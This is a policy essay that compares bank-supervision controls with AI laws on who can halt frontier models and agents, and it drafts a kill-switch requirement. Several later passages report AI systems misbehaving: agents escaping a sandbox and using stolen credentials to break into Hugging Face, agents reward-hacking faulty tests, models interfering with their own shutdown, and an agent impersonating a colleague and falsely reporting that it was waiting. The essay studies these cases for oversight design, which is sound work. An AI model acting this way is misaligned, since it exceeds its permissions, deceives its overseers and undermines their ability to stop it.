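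UK regulators rely on existing rules and named managers. The Mills Review ties controls to how much a system does without human involvement, as the OCC's framework does. But in the UK a senior manager may have to answer personally for those controls, while the OCC's framework adds no liability. A British bank would also find it harder to argue that a generative system falls outside the PRA's model principles, because those principles cover qualitative output.

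The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions in November 2025. They cover generative AI and agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Unlike the OCC's principle, this rating counts complexity as a risk in its own right. The invoice agent would still score highly on impact and reliance, but the drafting model's risk rating would be higher than under the OCC's principle because the model is hard to understand.

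MAS guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence, but MAS may consider how well a firm follows them in its overall assessment of the firm's risk. This makes them weaker than a binding rule but stronger than the American model guidance, under which non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's (HKMA) August 2024 circular on generative AI and consumer protection holds a bank's board and senior management accountable for decisions that generative AI drives. Under the circular, banks should keep a human in the loop who retains control of the decision during the early stage of using the technology with customers. The HKMA starts with the strictest arrangement and leaves room to relax it once a bank has experience. Deciding when the early stage is over is difficult, because a long run of good results also makes the human reviewers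 less attentive.

The European Union has gone furthest in making human intervention a legal requirement. Its AI Act classifies systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as "high-risk". Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. People must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

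Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend the system's use. A bank that builds its own credit model has the duties of both developer and deployer. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

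For the failing credit model, these articles would set binding requirements that cover several of the six questions. A competent person would need authority over the model, a working way to stop it and a legal reason to do so. The Act is less clear about whether that person must be independent of the business. The bank could assign oversight to a well-trained loan officer whose bonus depends on how many loans the model approves.

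The scope is also narrow. The credit-scoring category exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, and it covers only natural persons, so credit scores for companies fall outside it. A bank's fraud filter might freeze thousands of accounts by mistake without coming under these two articles. The duties also do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

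### Whether non-binding frameworks are enough

The US agencies have a practical reason for avoiding detailed rules on AI. The people who spoke to Reuters said the technology moves much faster than regulators can learn about it and write rules, so formal guidance could soon be out of date. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on existing frameworks. She did not rule out further guidance, adding that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

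The agencies can also point out that banks have legal duties when they use AI, even without a specific AI rule. Lending laws apply to a loan decision whether a person, a credit score or an AI agent made it. The OCC repeated in November that it expects all bank activities to be safe, sound and lawful, whatever the technology. A separate rulebook could duplicate these duties and burden small banks that use AI only to summarise meetings.

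This approach is part of what Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, called the biggest overhaul of bank supervision since the 2008 financial crisis. The regulators believe examiners had become too preoccupied with processes and minor issues and should concentrate on core financial risks. Critics believe the changes, taken together, will weaken the financial system.

An agent that nobody has ever tried to stop illustrates the critics' concern. The higher threshold for formal findings took effect on 2 November, two days before the OCC published its framework. An examiner can now use the framework to ask about suspension and testing. If the answers are poor, she may still be unable to require a fix, because a rehearsed shutdown is a process, and its absence causes no loss until the bank needs to stop the agent.

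Others object that the April guidance itself leaves out agents. American Banker argued that this leaves the work to every existing department, from procurement and records to legal and internal audit, each of which has to revise its assumptions. None of these departments is clearly in charge. The gap is wider for systems that detect money laundering, an area examiners say they care about, because in April the OCC (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model risk management applies to them.

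In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji argues that the worst case is a drifting model that makes thousands of slightly wrong or discriminatory decisions a day for months because nobody monitors it. A kill switch does not help if no one knows there is a reason to press it. He would extend the old model guidance, SR 11-7, to systems that act as well as predict. The credit model with irregular earners is an example of this kind of failure, and SR 11-7's instruction to track overrides might have revealed it.

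State attorneys general, who enforce state consumer laws, have defended binding state laws on AI. In May 2025, 40 of them from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, arguing that it would remove protections without replacing them with federal ones. They have also applied older laws to automated lending. In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. She alleged that, among other failings, it had not tested its underwriting models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement required the company to improve how it governs its models.

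This kind of enforcement is powerful, but it usually comes after the harm. In 2009, the US Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce a valid state lending law but may not inspect it as a supervisor would. State attorneys general are the officials most willing to impose consequences, but they therefore cannot inspect a national bank to see whether it can stop an automated system. The OCC's examiners can ask the bank to show them, though they now have a harder time insisting on it.

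The agencies' worry that rules will become outdated is most convincing for technical methods, because a test written for today's agents may well be useless in two years. It is much less convincing for a duty to name someone who can stop a system, give that person access and rehearse the stop. The EU's rule on kill functions for trading dates from 2017, and ESMA now applies it unchanged to firms whose signals come from generative AI.

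If a binding duty covered every AI tool, banks would have to produce shutdown plans even for software that drafts newsletters, and senior staff would sign them as uniformly as TSB's executives signed their attestations. To avoid this, a rule based on the OCC's own principle could apply only to systems that can move money, refuse customers or take other actions that are hard to reverse, and leave the rest to the bank's judgement.

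## What AI developers are asked to do, and what bank practice would add

A bank can disconnect itself from a supplier's AI model, but only the developer can stop the model for everyone. Developers also run systems that no customer sees. They may need to halt a training run, in which a model learns from data for weeks or months, or stop their own staff and agents from using an unreleased model. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, to get information they needed for a task (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A bank's kill switch could not stop agents like these, because they were working inside OpenAI.

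### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or evaded its developer's control.

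The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also cover incident response and internal governance. SB 53 does not require the company to name anyone who can halt a model, or to have the technical means to halt one. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability before training began.

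SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer's framework says that a safety officer may stop any training run, and the chief executive ignores her, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The Attorney General can't enforce a role that the framework never mentions, and a company can abolish the post as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would therefore probably advise a developer to promise as little as possible about who can stop what.

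The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act copies much of SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires each large developer to name a main contact and two alternates to receive inquiries from officials. An official who calls during an emergency may therefore reach someone who can answer questions but has no power over the model.

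Under both laws, a loss of control is reportable as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Unless someone was hurt, the break-in at Hugging Face would have to qualify on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bank experience suggests that near misses deserve more attention, since Knight Capital had a smaller trading error in 2011 and missed its warning of the larger one.

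### The EU Code and the companies' promises

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks these models pose to society. Articles 14 and 26, which give people authority over a bank's credit model, apply to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed.

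Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable. It should develop, release or use a model only if the risks are within those limits. Otherwise, its options include restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it. The developer also divides responsibility for risk among its board and executives, and at least one executive who monitors the risks should not also run research or product development. This is the clearest provision on independence from the business in any of these texts, but it does not require that executive to be the person who can halt the model.

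The companies' own frameworks give more detail about who decides, though companies revise them often. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to train further or release. Anthropic also promised procedures for pausing training, and incident drills. The officer then, Jared Kaplan, was also the company's chief science officer, so the person who could refuse a model had helped lead the research that produced it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and made its commitment to pause more conditional.

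Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a group of internal safety experts makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee of the board could halt a release. This gives power to people outside management, but a committee that meets periodically is better suited to delaying a launch than to stopping agents that are breaking into a server. Google DeepMind's framework assigns decisions to governance bodies and names no individual.

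| Question | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU Code | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | No one in particular; New York wants contacts for inquiries | Executives responsible for risk, but not specifically for stopping | An officer and the chief executive (Anthropic), the chief executive or a delegate (OpenAI), committees (Google DeepMind) |
| What triggers it? | Thresholds that the company chooses | Limits that the company sets in advance | Mainly dangerous capabilities found in tests |
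| By what technical means? | Not specified | Restriction and withdrawal are options | Little public detail |
| Can the holder act against the business? | SB 53 protects some whistleblowers | One executive is separate from research and products | OpenAI's board can overrule management |
| What proves that it works? | Published risk summaries, but no drills | Reports to the EU's AI Office | Anthropic promised exercises in 2025 |
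| What follows if nobody uses it? | Fines on the company of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Fines on the company under the AI Act | Action under state law if the company breaks its own framework |

The texts are most detailed on triggers, which mostly concern tests before release. They give much less guidance on whether an engineer who sees an agent misbehaving at night is allowed to stop it.

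### Who could stop a model on the government's side

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give state officials no comparable emergency power. Several proposals in Congress would create a federal one. They differ mainly on whether officials must persuade a judge before or after the model stops.

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's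 controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government would have to prove in court that a model is dangerous before blocking it. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June, but later promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws.

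The main rival is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with four colleagues. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users, purposes or means of access, and would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

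The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and lasting at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, and the developer could then go to court, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

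The same difference separates a bank validator who can restrict a model and argue afterwards from one who must first persuade the head of lending. The FRONTIER Act seems the better design for real emergencies, because its short deadlines limit the damage from a bad order, while a late order may be useless. Going to court first could cause that delay, since the developer holds most of the evidence about its model and officials may need days to turn an evaluator's warning into a case. There is still a serious argument for involving a court first. The Secretary is a political appointee, and an order could cost a company billions of dollars or punish one that the administration dislikes. Judges can also issue temporary orders quickly.

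Either system would still be slow compared with a computer. An evaluator could take 72 hours to report a danger, while Knight Capital's losses took 45 minutes. The government can use its power to keep a dangerous model off the market or force a reluctant company to act, but someone inside the company has to respond in the first hours.

A third bill tries to ensure that the company has the means to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, as TechRepublic's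 *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* explains. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The bill addresses the technical means more directly than the others do, but Knight also had the technical means to disconnect its router and had not told anyone when to use them.

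### Borrowing from bank supervision

Some researchers and lawmakers have already borrowed from banking. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, proposed that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defence", a structure common in banks. The people who build and run a system manage its risks, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. Schuett argued that this would help companies find risks that nobody covers and help boards oversee management better. The structure can still fail, however. JPMorgan had risk managers, validators and auditors at the time of its London Whale trading losses.

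New York put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's blog, Alston Privacy, the department now has direct authority over large AI developers in New York even if they have nothing to do with finance. Developers will pay the office's costs in proportionate shares, much as banks pay for the OCC. The department has staff who know how to question a company about its controls but may know little about training AI models.

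The FRONTIER Act comes closest to bank examination. Every very large developer would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would assess the developer's governance and safeguards, and could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

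A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. It would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to put their objections in writing, and JPMorgan's validators had no such reason. However, developers choose and pay their verifiers, which is a weakness. In Anthropic's draft, payment could not depend on the results, but an evaluator that reports problems might still not be hired again.

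None of these proposals includes an equivalent of the UK's senior managers regime. There is little evidence that making a named manager responsible gets bad systems stopped sooner, so it makes more sense to borrow the parts of bank practice that help someone act during an incident than to copy the whole regime.

### A draft requirement

A law or regulation based on bank experience could require the following of each large frontier developer.

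| Element | What the developer would have to do | Bank failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Named holder and deputy | Name an officer who may stop training, release or internal use, and a deputy with the same powers; keep one of them reachable at all times | Citigroup's usual monitoring team handed over its work because of staff leave, and the desk that took over escalated none of 284 alerts |
| Written triggers | List the events that require a stop, and act on them before finding the cause | Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading |
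| Direct technical access | Let both people stop the system without anyone else's permission or password | Knight had a $2 million position limit but never connected it to a control that could block orders |
| Independence from product targets | Keep their pay and promotion separate from launch dates and revenue | JPMorgan's validators may have overlooked flaws under pressure from the office that wanted the model |
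| Timed drills | Run unannounced drills on live systems twice a year and record how long each step takes | A Finnish trading firm had not tested its controls since installing them |
| Logs | Record every alert, stop, restart and decision not to stop, and every change to a trigger | Citigroup tripled a price threshold in March 2020 and did not review it for two years |
| Protection for good-faith stops | Ban retaliation for a stop that the person reasonably believed was necessary, even if the alarm was false | Employees at the fund manager Two Sigma recognised a weakness in its models, but the firm left it open for four years |

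The protection for good-faith stops has the weakest support from banking. None of the bank cases involved someone who lost a job over a false alarm, and the Two Sigma case concerns staff who found a problem, not staff who stopped a model. The main reason to include the protection is that, as on a trading desk, the drawbacks of a stop are easier to see than its benefits.

Suppose a developer has 2,000 agents doing research on its own computers, and one of its written triggers is an agent using a password that nobody gave it. The monitoring software detects this at 2 a.m. The deputy, who is on duty, cuts the agents' internet access within five minutes. The agents can still work on files inside the company, and the training run and the public chatbot continue as normal. Engineers then look for the cause. If they find that other agents have stolen passwords too, the deputy can shut down all 2,000.

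The deputy in this example needs several separate switches so that she can act before she is certain, as a trading firm can when it stops a single algorithm. A good drill would test each switch and how the alert reaches the person who would use it.

The draft also needs a rule for overruling a stop. The chief executive will sometimes be right to restart a system, but the stop should take effect first, and the chief executive should have to give written reasons for reversing it, copied to the board and the regulator. The log would then show whether the officer failed to act or someone else prevented her from acting. UK statements of responsibilities do not record this.

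Much of this could happen without a new law. New York's AI office decides what information developers must put in the disclosure statement they file every two years, so it could ask who can stop a model and when that person last did so in a drill. A developer would also have to file again whenever the answer materially changed. The office could probably not force a company to give someone the power, but few companies would want to report that nobody has it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including their internal governance, and could include the elements in those requirements. The same bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, such as transparency about catastrophic risk and incident reporting, so it might prevent New York from adding these questions.

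### The dismissals at OpenAI

A named officer needs enough standing to displease her employer, but outsiders find it hard to judge whether she has it, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

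The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts, which Chan describes. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

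OpenAI rejects this account. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It has not said exactly what the researchers shared.

The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. A company that handles dangerous information has good reasons to control what its staff share with outsiders, and a bank would also discipline an employee who sent out confidential files without permission. But a company that wanted to get rid of inconvenient researchers could give the same explanation. Nothing in the reports suggests that any of the three had the power to stop a model, so the case is about the standing of safety staff in general.

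SB 53 would probably not resolve the dispute. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but only when they disclose information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem. Disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR are not covered. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. An employee who is simply cooperating with an investigator may not meet that test, although other laws could apply.

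If an employee does qualify, the protection is fairly strong. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The draft requirement could use the same standard for a good-faith stop. It could also borrow a simpler protection from banking, where staff can answer an examiner's questions because the examiner has a legal right to ask them. If licensed verifiers had the same right, an employee would not need to guess how much her employer wanted her to share. The rules would have to define which questions the right covers, since a general permission to share secrets with any evaluator would be reckless.

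### No licence and no resident examiners

The requirement would also be backed by weaker enforcement than similar rules in banking. A bank needs a licence to operate, and the largest US banks have examiners who work with them all year. AI developers have no such licence or examiners. New York's disclosure statement is a little like a licence, in that a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without one, but the developer only has to list its owners, addresses and contacts and pay its share of the costs. It does not have to show that it can control its models, and the penalty for filing late is $1,000 a day.

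The fines are also small. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest its framework duty covers, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The PRA fined TSB's chief information officer about a tenth of his annual income, whereas neither state law provides for fining an individual officer for failing to stop a model.

Heavier personal fines would not clearly help. An officer who faces heavy fines for missing a danger may stop systems too often, or decline the job and leave it to someone less careful. It would be fairer to punish the company if it failed to give her access, skipped the drills or altered the logs. A regulator can also prove these failures without showing that a catastrophe was likely. Rules against them would resemble the clear duties in the EU's trading rules more than the US bank agencies' new test of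 whether a practice could cause material harm.

The lack of examiners is a bigger problem, because a developer could record its own drills as passed whether or not they worked. Licensed verifiers would help if they could choose the date of a drill and watch it. They could time how long it takes to cut off a model's internet access without understanding everything about the model. But a verifier who visits occasionally would learn less about office politics than an examiner who has worked on site for two years, and politics may determine whether the officer uses her power.

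### The cost of wrong stops

Developers could reasonably object that false alarms would be expensive. The cost varies a lot with what the officer stops. If pausing a training run wastes $3 million a day in computing, a two-day pause costs about $6 million. The pause does not destroy the work, because developers save copies of a model as it trains. If an incident would cause $1 billion in damage, the pause is worth it, in purely financial terms, when the chance that it prevents the incident is above 0.6%.

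Turning off a public model that hospitals, banks and software companies depend on might cost its users $150 million a day. A one-day stop would then be worth its cost only if it had at least a 15% chance of preventing a $1 billion incident. Disabling only the model's ability to act on websites might cost $10 million a day, which would lower the threshold to 1%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out deaths, but the differences show why a single rule such as "stop if in doubt" would work well for internal experiments and badly for a service with millions of users.

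The written triggers should therefore require an immediate stop only where stopping would cause little disruption, such as cutting off a group of internal agents. For a public service, a trigger could require a narrow restriction at once and a decision within an hour about whether to restrict the rest of the service. The company would also need a fallback for customers who depend on the model, just as banks need one in case a supplier fails.

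False alarms are also expensive. If a trigger pauses training 20 times a year at $6 million per pause, the company loses $120 million, and somebody will want to loosen the trigger. Loosening it may be the right decision if all 20 alarms were false. The draft would allow this, but the change would appear in the log with a name and a reason, and the next drill would test the new setting.

Competition makes each of these decisions harder. A developer that pauses for two weeks while its rivals continue may lose customers and staff, and the officer will know this even if her bonus does not depend on it. A requirement that applies to all large developers would reduce the disadvantage of having a strict officer, but not the losses from being the only one that has to pause.

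## Where the comparison fails for general-purpose agents

A bank's credit model does one job, runs on servers the bank can list, and stops when an engineer switches it off. Bank controls depend on conditions like these, although the rules rarely state them. Most of these conditions hold only partly for a general-purpose agent. A developer could therefore name an officer to shut an agent down, give her an off switch and rehearse its use, and still be unable to stop what the agent had started.

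### A stated purpose

Validators can test the credit model because the bank has said what it is for, which is to predict which applicants will repay. They can eventually compare its predictions with actual repayments.

A bank might describe the purpose of a general-purpose agent as "helping staff with their work", which rules out almost nothing, and nobody could test all of that work. If the agent has 20 tools and a task takes five tool calls, there are 3.2 million possible sequences (20⁵). A validator who tried 1,000 of them would cover about 0.03%. Most of the sequences would never occur in practice, but the validator can't be sure which ones will.

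Developers publish little that would help a supervisor. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. Only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, not just the model inside it. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30.

A partial substitute is to define the agent by what it can access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends registering each agent's owner, business purpose, permitted tools and right to create further agents, and requiring a new approval or narrower permissions when the tools change. An agent that a bank approved to read calendars poses a different risk once it can send email, even if its code is unchanged. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework similarly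 suggests that a bank may record what an agent is not designed to do and who may invoke it. A validator can check such boundaries, for example by confirming that the agent cannot make payments, but this does not show whether the agent does its work well.

### Open-ended actions

Software can check a credit score, or the price and size of a trading order, against a hard limit. An email has no comparable number to check. The sentence "We can keep your rate until March" may be a courtesy, a mistake or a binding promise, depending on who receives it and what the bank told them before.

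One could set limits according to whether an action is reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. They judged that 203 of the tools change something, and put 115 of these in the class that is hardest to recover from and only 31 in the class that allows exact restoration. Exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the person or system responsible can put it back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

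These ratings are draft judgements about tools, made with AI assistance, and do not measure how often agents cause lasting harm. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 cases with an AI's help, the new rating matched the original in 75 and was stricter in 67.

A bank could require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded agent runs. In the runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent, they could trace 29 harmful actions. Their rule would have held all 29 for approval, while a simpler rule that required approval for every change would have held 18. But in 1,209 ordinary runs, their rule would have required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler rule. At that rate, a bank that gave agents 2,000 tasks a day would need more than 3,000 approvals a day, which would cause approval fatigue.

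### A single gateway

A trading algorithm can send all its orders to the exchange through one connection that the firm can close. An agent with email, a web browser and access to code can act in many ways, and each may have its own password or key.

Staufer and colleagues found documented controls for pausing or stopping 20 of the 30 agents. Four others, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment, which makes a false alarm more disruptive. Only ten agents gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. The researchers read documentation and did not test the products, so some agents may have undocumented controls, and some documented controls may not work. Some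 of the products have probably changed since the study.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested such controls in six open-source frameworks for building agents. Pausing, cancelling and timing out did not reliably hold back every action in any of them. For example, an agent might decide to pay a supplier and email them about it in the same step, with only the payment needing approval. In the five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the email could go out while the payment was waiting, so rejecting the payment would come too late to stop the email. In tests with real AI models, this kind of failure occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural tasks the models made one change at a time, so the problem may be uncommon in everyday use.

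Agents from different companies can be even harder to stop. A2A, a protocol that lets them work together, allows requests to cancel a task, but "success is not guaranteed", according to documentation quoted in *Airlock* (2026).

To fix this, Khan rebuilt the gateway as a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if the bank closes every other route the agent could use. Some AI models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests, which a trading algorithm does not do, and this is another reason to put the gateway outside the agent's control.

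A gate is better at blocking all actions than at blocking only certain ones. On an unfamiliar website, for example, it may be unclear whether a click adds a laptop to the basket or buys it.

### Harm that shows up in money

When a trading algorithm runs away, the firm can measure its position in dollars within seconds. A credit model's losses appear more slowly, but a default is a clear event that the bank would record anyway. An agent may work from a false assumption that causes no losses at first and that nobody records.

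Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a one-hour task, that would mean an error after 11 minutes and another 40 minutes before the failure was visible. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers used an AI model to classify the errors, and the runs came from research collections, so the percentages may not apply to agents in a bank.

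In another reported case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A spending cap would not have stopped the agent, because it spent nothing.

A bank can use triggers that are not measured in dollars. It could pause any agent that changes a user account, or limit how many outsiders an agent may contact in an hour. It could also have a separate checker compare the agent's assumptions with the facts, which Wang and colleagues think would have applied to many of the errors they found. These triggers are cruder than a loss limit. Some agents have good reasons to change user accounts, so pausing them all would cause false alarms, and each false alarm makes people more likely to ignore the next alarm.

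### A known number of copies

Knight Capital had eight servers to update and missed one. A company using agents may not know how many are running, because one agent can start others to do parts of its task. According to investigators cited in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages in OpenAI's July incident, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

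Agents can also change one another's behaviour. Two copies of the credit model may make the same mistake, but neither learns it from the other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, built from six frontier models. Preregistration makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

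The agents received programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass that test. They could comply by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting that the test was faulty.

When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave them a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record included a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it included only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not remove its influence. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after the cheat appeared in their record.

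Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

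The results may not apply to other kinds of work, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed greatly, and agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Still, the experiments suggest that stopping the first agent to cheat may not stop the cheating.

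They are also relevant to restarting agents after a stop. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had met an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A company should therefore probably start new agents with a clean record instead of resuming the old ones.

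To address the counting problem, a company can give each registered agent permissions that expire unless someone renews them. A forgotten copy then loses its access even if nobody finds it. Deleting an agent's identity when its work is over also helps. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent whose session has merely ended may keep its registration and trusted connections to other systems.

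### One firm in control

A bank that builds and runs its own credit model can stop it without asking anyone, but control over an agent is usually split among three parties. The developer controls the model, the deployer controls the tools and permissions, and the user gives the instructions and may give the agent access to their accounts. Perez points out that each party can stop only part of the system. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose customers build business agents on its platform using OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee everything the agents will be used for, and its customers cannot inspect how the model works.

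The party that notices the harm may also be unable to stop it at the source. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and stopped it on its own servers without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI could have shut down the agents, but took four more days to trace the attack to them.

A developer's own stop can be too broad. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. Any bank that relied on Fable 5 would have needed its fallback for more than two weeks because of a dispute it had no part in.

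Split control also makes it less clear whose order to stop counts. Perez mentions an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on a stranger's instructions. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A named officer would need both the authority to stop the agent and a way to prove who she is.

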